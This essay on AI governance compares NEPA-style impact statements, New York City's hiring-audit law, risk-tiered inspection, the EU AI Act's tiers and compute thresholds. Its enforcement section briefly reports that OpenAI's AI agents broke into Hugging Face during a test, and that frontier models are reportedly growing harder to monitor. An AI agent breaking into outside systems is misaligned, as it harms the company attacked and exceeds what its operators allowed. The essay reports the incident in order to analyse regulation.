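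Perhaps the best reply is that building a risk model is useful even if nobody trusts its overall estimate. It makes people say how they think a harm would come about, and it shows which stage most limits attackers. Suppose an attack has five stages, of which four succeed 90 per cent of the time and the last only 8 per cent, so that the whole attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. An AI system that makes the first four stages certain raises this to 8 per cent, while one that doubles the success rate of the last stage raises it to more than 10 per cent. A developer who knows this will test for skill at the last stage, and a defender will guard it. Both would be right to do so even if the numbers were fairly inaccurate.

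The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports this view. In 1978 a review panel praised the method but reported that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of danger while regulators were concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

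## Does making risk assessments public hold developers and agencies to account?

Critics were able to find faults in the Reactor Safety Study because the government had published it. The public accountability model makes that kind of publication a legal duty. The estimates can be rough because readers can dispute them. But someone has to read them and have some way to put pressure on those responsible if the estimates look wrong.

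### How an environmental impact statement works

The original example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970. It applies when a US federal agency builds, funds or approves something. If a state wants federal money for roadwork, for example, the agency that controls the money first considers whether the environmental effects could be significant. If the agency is unsure, it writes a short assessment to find out. Repaving an existing road usually needs no study, but a new highway through a wetland would almost certainly need a full environmental impact statement.

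The statement has to describe the effects the agency can reasonably foresee, including damage it can't avoid. It also has to compare alternatives, such as a different route or no highway at all. Federal rules used to call this comparison the heart of the document. A reader can't judge whether the damage is worth accepting without knowing what else the agency could have done.

For decades, the agency then published a draft and took comments for at least 45 days. If a resident pointed out that the traffic forecast was ten years old, the agency had to answer her in the final statement, though it didn't have to agree. It normally waited another 30 days before deciding. The White House council that wrote these rules withdrew them in 2025. Agencies now follow their own procedures, some of which make taking comments on a draft optional.

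Opponents who find the study inadequate can sue if they have standing, which means at least one of them must show that the project would injure her personally, perhaps because she fishes in that wetland. The judge decides only whether the agency took a reasonable look at the consequences. If it didn't, the judge can send the study back to be fixed and stop the work until then. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency can write that its highway will destroy the wetland and build it anyway, as long as no other law forbids it.

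A law like this can still change what gets built. Officials sometimes drop a plan when they see the study, or when they imagine a newspaper reporting it. A lawsuit could also delay a project for years, so builders had good reason to settle with their opponents or to avoid the worst damage from the start. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that lower courts enforced the procedure so strictly that the law became "oftentimes fatal to federal projects", though many environmentalists would say that the law was working.

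### The Utah railway

In 2025 the Supreme Court made such lawsuits much harder to win. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The Board's environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). But an appeals court found that the Board had said too little about the drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil at its destination.

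The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises the ruling as holding that the appeals court should have deferred substantially to the Board, and that the Board did not have to study other projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. The opinion describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a judge who finds a study defective can order more analysis without cancelling the approval. Even a successful lawsuit may therefore not stop construction.

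Commentators disagree about how new this is. The Cato Institute, which welcomes the decision, points out that the Supreme Court had never ruled for anyone challenging a project under NEPA. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the law professor Glicksman (2025) doubts that sweeping deference to agencies could suddenly become a "bedrock principle". Both can be right, because opponents of projects had won in the lower courts.

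The decision interprets one environmental statute and doesn't bind anyone who writes an AI law. But it let the Board leave out the effects of separate projects, which matters for lawmakers who copy NEPA for AI. Nearly all the harm from a frontier model happens when someone other than its developer uses it. If the developer could treat every customer's product as a separate project, the assessment would cover little beyond electricity use. A law on AI would have to name downstream uses explicitly.

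### Four attempts to do the same for AI

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies. Before buying software, such as a system that flags families for child welfare visits, an agency would publish its own assessment of the likely effects. The public could comment, and people could challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. The proposal went further than NEPA by requiring agencies to let outside researchers examine the systems. Researchers need that access to inspect software, whereas a highway's opponents can visit the affected wetland themselves.

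A 2021 Washington State bill, SB 5116, would have required state agencies to publish an accountability report on each automated decision system and take public comments. The legislature never passed it and instead set up a working group to study the subject.

The proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act is aimed mainly at private companies and would give the public only limited information about their assessments. Under the 2022 version, large companies would assess systems they use for critical decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission would publish some information about each system and a yearly report on general trends, but the full assessments would stay with the companies. The first version, from 2019, let each company decide whether to publish anything. Congress did not pass the 2019, 2022 or 2023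 versions, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

Canada is the only one of the four with a binding rule. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before they use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels. At the upper two levels, a human has to make the final decision. The department publishes the results on a government website, so anyone can look up, for example, how the immigration department rated the software that sorts visitor visa applications. But the department answers the questions about its own system, and the rule sets no period for public comment. The rule also doesn't apply to private companies.

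All of these schemes depend on a fairly long series of events. A woman who applies for a job with an employer that uses ranking software, for example, has to learn that the software exists, find the assessment, understand it, and be able to act on it by complaining, suing or applying elsewhere. The employer also has to have written honestly about its own product. New York City has come closest to testing whether this happens.

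### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for employers: having an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publishing a summary of the results, and telling candidates that the tool is used. The audit is much narrower than an impact statement. It consists mostly of impact ratios, the comparison behind the federal four-fifths rule for hiring. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75, below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

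The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council that the law forbids employers to use a tool without a recent audit. It doesn't forbid them to use one that does badly in the audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best-known attempt to find out what the law achieved. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They recorded anything that looked like a bias audit or a notice to candidates. The researchers checked these findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

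| | Employers searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the researchers insist that nobody can know how many employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit may not use such a tool at all, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether anyone has done anything wrong.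 When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The students' findings are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Selective publication could badly mislead the public. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and half of the tools fail. If 20 employers with passing tools publish their audits and only one with a failing tool does, the public will see 21 audits, and 95 per cent of them will show a passing tool.

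Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help start a federal discrimination case that costs far more. The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers used this exception to omit a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for Indigenous applicants, the group with the fewest hires.

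The law was supposed to inform job applicants, but the audits were hard to find and of little use to them. Students who failed to find an audit or notice had typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages. When students thought they had found an audit, they were right less than a third of the time, because large employers' sites are full of privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. None of the 13 distinct audits explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The law doesn't require audits to state that a lower ratio means a worse result.

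The study's sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it covers mainly professional jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers email to applicants. The study also took place only a few months after the law came into effect, and employers often take a while to comply with a new law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The shortage of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that few applicants had grounds to complain.

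The department also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. This seems to me the most worrying result, because only the department could impose fines, and it had missed most of what a careful reader could find. It hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

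The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that he has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority and that the mayor has given the department more money and staff. The law's poor record may therefore reflect weak enforcement as much as weak design. With better inspectors, employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

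They would also have to judge audits that can differ a great deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may leave out certain years of data if it discloses the choice.

New York City agencies have similar trouble keeping track of their own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a public inventory that relies on agencies to report the tools they use. State auditors found the inventory incomplete, and nobody can contest assessments of the systems it omits.

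### What companies will write down

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted much of this in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He points out that only the developer knows how its system works and what it tried during development, so a regulator who wants a useful assessment needs the developer to cooperate and can't easily tell when it doesn't.

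A risk assessment must satisfy people inside the company who have other concerns. Suppose an engineer writes that a hiring tool rejects too many applicants over 50. A company lawyer will see that sentence as evidence for a future plaintiff, and may suggest "further work on age-related performance" instead. A manager with a launch date will prefer problems that the team can fix quickly. After a few rounds, the staff learn which answers cause no trouble, and the assessment becomes a form to fill in without anyone having to lie.

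Selbst separates two purposes of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about social harm while they can still change the design. He expects company incentives to make this difficult, at least at first. The second is to create a record from which regulators can learn, and he thinks this can succeed even if many companies comply badly. Even evasive assessments would show which tests companies run and which groups they never check. Over time, companies would also hire people to do the assessments, and some would care about doing them well. He advises regulators to learn how developers already work, so they can request documents at points where a team would normally pause to review its work.

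The evidence from New York supports Selbst's pessimism more than his optimism. Employers withheld audits, much as he would expect, and there are few signs that their habits changed. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The researchers think the law's main benefit may come from making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. This is close to what Selbst hoped for, but the researchers could observe very little of what happened inside the companies.

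Developers of large AI models are similarly reluctant to disclose information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies on whistleblowers. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

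The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also collected the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

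For risk assessments, disclosures that outsiders can't check are a bigger problem than a lack of disclosure. Companies usually publish some results of safety tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

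The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues don't establish why they scored highest, but a bank that is about to buy a model can demand documents and buy from a competitor if it doesn't get them, which someone using a free chatbot can't easily do. If that is the reason, disclosure works best where the reader already has some power over the developer. The index also predates most of the requirements in state frontier-model laws to publish safety documents. It measures only what companies disclose, so a company with a dangerous model could still score 95.

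### Objections and replies

One objection to disclosure rules is that they don't prohibit the harms they reveal. Under Local Law 144, an employer can publish an audit showing that its tool selects women at half the rate of men, and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Defenders of disclosure reply that other laws prohibit the harms. NEPA works alongside laws on clean water and endangered species, and a bad bias audit can support a discrimination case. Lawmakers can also combine disclosure and prohibition in one statute. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers about AI in employment decisions and has prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

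*Null Compliance* suggests a minimum impact ratio, even if the exact figure is arbitrary. A minimum would give the published number some force, but it would also make an unfavorable audit even riskier to publish. The paper therefore also proposes that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer says about how it uses the score, and the two changes need to be made together.

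Another objection is that an assessment describes a system only at the time of the assessment. A highway changes little once it is built, but a vendor can retrain its hiring tool in March and make January's audit obsolete. Assessments can also take too long. In the 2010s, federal agencies took about four and a half years on average to finish an environmental impact statement. If a developer took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time the assessment was done.

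The usual answer is to require updates. Federal agencies have to supplement an impact statement when important new information appears, Canadian departments have to revise their assessments when a system's functions change, and New York requires a new audit every year. Congress also tried to speed up impact statements in 2023 by limiting most of them to 150 pages and two years. Both measures are sensible, but an outsider may have no way of knowing that a vendor has changed its software and that an update is due.

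The hardest objection to answer is that asking people to comment on a risk assessment can shift the work of finding faults from the agency paid to run the system to the people it may hurt. People who depend on welfare payments may be the most exposed to a faulty benefits system, but they are probably the least able to spend an evening reading a technical report.

Supporters reply that most people don't need to read the documents themselves, because unions, journalists and civil rights groups can do it for them. NEPA has generally worked this way, with environmental organisations supplying the lawyers and scientists. But such groups have limited time too. In New York, 155 students checking four employers each could have spent up to 310 hours searching for audits, even with a university organising them. A single public collection of audits in a standard format, which the researchers recommend,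 would reduce that search to minutes. It would be less help to an applicant who found a damning audit there. Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue, and an employer doesn't have to offer her a human reviewer unless another law requires it, so in many cases her only option would be not to apply.

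## Can regulators sort AI systems by risk and put their effort where it matters most?

New York City's consumer department mostly waited for complaints about hiring tools and received few. No department could inspect every employer, so officials must choose where to look. Under the risk-tiered enforcement model, they choose in advance by rating the risk of firms, uses or systems. The European Union has built its AI Act around such tiers, but most experience of how accurate such ratings are comes from older industries.

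### Too many visits to the pet cemetery

In 2004 Britain's finance minister asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, to review how the government inspects companies. His report, *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton 2005), covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than 3 million inspections a year. Many inspectors were going to the wrong places. One pet cemetery, which counted as a waste site, got eight visits a year. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers, who check things like shop scales, made over 72,000 visits to businesses they had rated low-risk but failed to visit 40 per cent of those they had rated high-risk. If each visit covered a different business, redirecting about 23,000 of the low-risk visits, or about a third, would have been enough to reach every high-risk business they missed.

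Hampton also compared how often officers tested measuring equipment with how often they found errors. They tested 22 per cent of the measures that pubs use to serve alcohol and found 2 per cent of those wrong. They tested only 10 per cent of traders' weights but found 6 per cent of those wrong, so a check on weights was three times as likely to find an error.

He recommended that every regulator base its inspections on a risk assessment and inspect nobody without a reason. The Environment Agency had already tried this after auditors criticised it for visiting waste sites too often. After it began rating the sites by risk, its inspections fell by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. That figure measures the effort saved but not the effect on pollution.

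The finance minister had asked Hampton for ways to reduce the burden on business without lowering standards. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008) describes the result as an ambitious programme to cut those burdens. The model was therefore meant both to make better use of inspectors' time and to use less of it, and a government short of money can easily cut the time without using it better.

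### How a score becomes an inspection

Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, explain how such schemes work in practice. Officials first choose the risks they want to prevent and how much of each to tolerate. They then assess each firm on the danger inherent in its business and on how well its managers control that danger. They use the resulting score or rank to decide how much inspection the firm gets.

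Suppose an agency supervises three companies that sell AI software. For each product, an inspector rates how much harm a failure would do and how likely a failure is, both from 1 to 5. She lowers the likelihood rating if the managers are careful and raises it if they are careless, then multiplies the two ratings. A company that scores 15 or more gets 20 days of inspection a year, one that scores between 6 and 14 gets five days, and the rest get a visit only if somebody complains.

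| Product | Harm | Likelihood | Adjustment for management | Score | Inspection days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool with 2,000 employers as customers | 5 | 4 | −1 (tests for bias every month) | 5 × 3 = 15 | 20 |
| Exam-grading software in 30 schools | 3 | 3 | +1 (ignored a warning last year) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 |
| Chatbot for a chain of shoe shops | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0 |

If the hiring company's managers made a slightly better impression and the inspector adjusted by 2 instead of 1, the score would drop to 10 and the company would lose three-quarters of its inspection days, although nothing about the software had changed. The adjustment is also the most subjective number in the table, since it depends on one person's opinion of the managers.

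Multiplying harm by likelihood also hides rare disasters, as averaging does. A product rated 5 for harm and 1 for likelihood scores the same as one rated 1 for harm and 5 for likelihood, and here neither would be inspected.

Black and Baldwin warn that a risk score can look certain even when the person who chose it was unsure. The UK's Financial Services Authority sorted firms into fifteen categories, and probably no one could reliably tell category nine from category ten. Most regulators also record only the level of a risk, but Canada's banking regulator requires its supervisors to say whether the risk is rising or falling and over what period.

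Risk scores also determine who gets money, so people inside an agency have reasons to distort them. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, describe departments that "bid up" their own risks to attract staff. An agency may also label only as many firms high-risk as its inspectors can visit. They write that "low risk" in practice means low priority. An AI regulator with ten engineers might report a short list of dangerous systems only because it lacks the staff to handle a longer one.

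### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in Newcastle that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, while its competitors relied more on savers' deposits. When those markets seized up in the summer of 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help, and its customers queued in the street to withdraw their money. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

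The Financial Services Authority had rated Northern Rock eighteen months earlier. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that a review panel decided the bank deserved the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. The authority understood how much damage a failure could do, because it classed the bank as "high impact". But its chief executive, Hector Sants, told members of Parliament that the authority had mistakenly thought the bank had a very low probability of getting into trouble, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA criticised over Northern Rock crisis*.

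The authority's internal auditors then reviewed how its staff had supervised the bank, and it published a summary in March 2008, some details of which Moore (2008) gives in *The blame game*. Supervisors held eight meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, compared with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. None took place in 2005 and one in 2006. Of the seven in 2007, five were on the same day and two were by telephone. Until February 2007, Northern Rock's supervisors worked in teams that mainly supervised insurance companies. The bank was also the only high-impact firm without a programme for reducing its risks. Sants told Parliament that three of the authority's more than 2,000 staff worked on the bank permanently, though other teams visited, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*.

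The head of internal audit concluded that the risk-based framework was sound but that supervisors had applied it badly. The authority added, in a statement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, that proper supervision might not have saved the bank. The Treasury Committee placed the main blame on the bank's directors.

Still, the auditors' verdict on the framework seems too generous. As The CFO points out, the authority's standard procedures didn't require supervisors to give the review panel any serious financial analysis. A team could follow them perfectly and leave the panel unaware of how unusual the bank's borrowing was.

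The low rating also meant that supervisors rarely visited the bank, so they learned little that might have led them to raise the rating. The process didn't require them to look again when the bank's circumstances changed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake more quickly, because a developer can replace its product several times in three years. One remedy is to spend a small part of the inspection budget on firms picked at random from the low-rated group, mainly to check whether the ratings are right.

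### The AI Act's tiers

European lawmakers wrote most of the risk ratings into the AI Act so that no official has to score each company. A system's tier depends mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the currently banned practices, which the EU added to in 2026, and gives examples of high-risk uses.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and "nudification" apps from December 2026 | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
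| High-risk | Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan | The provider must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

Under the EU's AI Act, a hiring tool that ranks applicants is high-risk. The Act exempts systems on the high-risk list that do only a narrow or preparatory job, such as finding duplicate files, but the exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants does. A feature that claimed to read candidates' emotions from video interviews would probably be illegal. A chatbot that only told candidates where to park would have to be identified as a chatbot but would face few other requirements.

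The vendor's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that year, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. One argument for the delay was that the technical standards, which spell out what companies should do, weren't ready. Because of the delay, nobody can yet measure whether the high-risk tier makes hiring tools fairer.

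Sorting by use does not work for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. Lawmakers therefore added a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could affect the whole European market or society at large. Their developers have to test them, reduce the largest risks and report serious incidents.

National authorities will supervise hiring tools, while the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, order a developer to take a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

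By late November, the reported enforcement consisted mainly of requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

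The Commission concentrated its effort on two companies out of the many thousands that work with AI. The incidents had already made headlines around the world, so it didn't need a system of tiers to find them. Tiers would be useful if they helped officials find problems before journalists did.

The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build up the staff and skills to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Northern Rock's supervisors could ask the bank almost anything, but this did little good because they rarely asked and did little analysis. The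 Commission's legal powers will likewise be useful only to the extent that it can understand developers' answers.

### Counting operations

To decide which general-purpose models belong in the systemic-risk class, lawmakers used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Engineers can estimate the computation with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

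An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because the computer performs about two operations for each parameter and token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it.

Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

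6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Anyone who trains a model with more than that must notify the Commission, and the law presumes that the model has systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so the same model falls well short of both. Its developer would have to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to cross them. The model is equally dangerous under all three laws. The thresholds differ because the legislatures wanted to cover different numbers of developers.

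Compute appeals to regulators because it is easy to measure. A developer knows the approximate total before training begins, since it has to buy or rent the chips, and an inspector can compare the declared figure with the developer's electricity and cloud bills. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a hospital, by contrast, requires the finished model, skilled testers and several weeks. A compute threshold also excludes nearly every university and start-up without requiring them to file anything. If officials use the threshold only to decide which models to test, it doesn't have to identify dangerous ones precisely, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some paperwork.

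Dangerous models below the EU threshold are the bigger worry, and there will probably be more of them. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount they need halves every year, a skill that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to produce today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. And a model that spends an hour on a problem can often solve things that it couldn't solve in a second, but the threshold counts only the computation used in training.

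Developers can also avoid a fixed threshold. The developer in the example could stop training at 5.5 trillion tokens, after 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would be slightly worse, but the developer would have considerably fewer legal duties.

Critics add that the EU's threshold was partly a political bargain. They say France and Germany pressed for a figure that would spare two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission can change the threshold and add other criteria, such as results on standard tests, but no single figure will solve the problem. Lowering it to keep up with more efficient training will catch more harmless models as chips get cheaper, while raising it to spare those models will let more small but capable ones escape. Regulators can therefore use compute to choose models to examine, but they shouldn't ignore a model just because it used little.

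### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that lawmakers regulate the companies most likely to build dangerous models instead of trying to pick out the models themselves. The law might apply to a company once it spent more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. The company's duties would then cover how it runs its business, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

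The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly good argument for supervising AI companies. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test at the time, so a law that applied only when a product went on sale would have applied too late. Supervising the company also avoids arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one. Authorities supervise banks in much the same way, examining the institution rather than each loan.

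Northern Rock shows that focusing on particular institutions can fail if the authority picks the wrong ones. Spending is also an imperfect guide to danger. A large retailer might spend billions on software that recommends shoes, while a small team adapts a freely available model to write malicious code. A spending threshold would cover the retailer unless lawmakers limited it to research on frontier models. They would then have to define a frontier model again, most likely by its compute.

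California's law already combines the two approaches. It covers only developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law therefore doesn't cover the retailer, but it also does nothing about the small team, and probably no threshold based on size could.

### Which tier is this system in?

Risk tiers help a regulator only if people can tell which tier a system belongs to. In early 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reported an attempt to classify 106 systems that companies might use. (appliedAI is a German organisation that promotes the use of AI.) The study found that 18 per cent were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40 per cent were unclear. Depending on how courts and officials read the text, from 19 to about 61 of the systems could have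 been high-risk. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent to be high-risk when it proposed the law.

The doubtful cases fell mainly under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Employment covers managing workers as well as ranking applicants. If software assigns warehouse shifts, for example, someone has to decide whether that counts as managing workers or only as scheduling.

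The figures are a little unfair to the final law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the work predates the exemption for narrow tasks, that the systems were mostly industrial, and that some descriptions were too thin to classify. The institute's later *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* looked at 628 German AI start-ups, judging each by the riskiest use of its product. Only 69 of them, or 11 per cent, could not be classified. Of the rest, about a quarter were high-risk, another quarter had transparency duties, and nearly half were low-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23 per cent if none of the unclassified companies were high-risk and 34 per cent if all of them were, a much narrower range than before. Part of the improvement may come from the method, since researchers used a language model to help classify the companies and checked its work by hand.

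So it has probably become easier to say which tier a system is in, but some legal scholars argue that the boundaries between tiers are in the wrong places and that the AI Act isn't really risk-based. Lawmakers drew up the list of high-risk uses with little evidence about how often each one causes harm, then changed it in negotiations without much explanation. The list covers simple, predictable software as well as systems that learn from data, though the simple kind is usually easier to control. The Act leaves out military AI and leaves self-driving cars largely to other laws.

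These critics also object that the tiers consider harm but not benefit. In medicine, for instance, an opaque system can be more accurate than one whose reasoning a doctor can follow. European medical device law lets manufacturers argue that a benefit outweighs a risk. It isn't clear whether the AI Act allows the same argument about opacity, so a hospital might have to give up some accuracy to get a system it can explain. Other critics think nobody should weigh fundamental rights against benefits at all.

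The critics would prefer to judge each system on its own facts, which would be more accurate if somebody neutral did the judging. But there are too many systems for officials to assess individually, so companies would assess themselves, and many would probably decide, as employers in New York did, that the law didn't apply to them. A fixed list gives a company less room for that argument. A vendor of CV-sorting software can find its product on the list in five minutes, and so can its customers and competitors. The vendor can then start work on compliance without first paying a lawyer to estimate how dangerous its software is.

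This seems a good defence of having a list, though not of every item on it. The Commission can add and remove high-risk uses, and it must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits when it does. If the evidence shows that exam-scoring software rarely does harm, the Commission can take it off the list without abandoning fixed categories.

Companies still have to put themselves in the right category, and a company that wrongly claims an exemption saves money and attracts less attention. Hampton saw a similar problem in waste management, where one company avoided the licensing rules for two years, saved over £250,000, and was fined £25,000. If inspectors catch one such company in ten, the fine has to exceed £2.5 million to make cheating unprofitable. The AI Act allows fines on that scale, but whether vendors worry about them will depend on how often officials check the systems vendors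 have declared harmless.

### When the use changes

Assigning a risk tier by use also requires someone to know the use in advance. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot was previously subject only to transparency requirements, but this use is high-risk. Under the AI Act, someone who changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of a provider. The rule is logical, but the recruiter has probably never heard of it, and it is hard to see how an inspector would find out about the new use.

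The categories also go out of date. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no special class for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to add one while they were still negotiating. In 2026, after the original bans had taken effect, they added the ban on nudification apps, which had already reached the public.

Black and Baldwin suggest that regulators separate stable low risks from those that could change before the next review. They also distinguish activities that could never do much harm from those that are safe only because somebody controls them well. A spam filter is a stable low risk. A chatbot for lonely teenagers might do little harm as long as its developer keeps it from encouraging self-harm, but one careless update could change that. A regulator who gives both products a low rating and reviews them only every three years would repeat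 the mistake made with Northern Rock.

### Many small risks

Most firms and systems end up in the lower tiers, where regulators plan to do the least. Black and Baldwin give the example of farms that each let a little effluent into a river. An inspector who rates the farms one at a time will find each one low-risk, even though their combined effluent kills the fish. If she rates the practice of washing out milking parlours across all the farms, she'll see a large risk.

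Harm from minor AI systems can add up in the same way. Suppose a high-risk hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people a year, while 4,000 minor systems, such as customer-service chatbots, each cost five people money by giving them false information about refunds. The minor systems harm 20,000 people, twice as many as the hiring tool. The hiring tool may still deserve more attention because it harms each person more, but a regulator can't make that comparison without totaling the harm from the lower tier.

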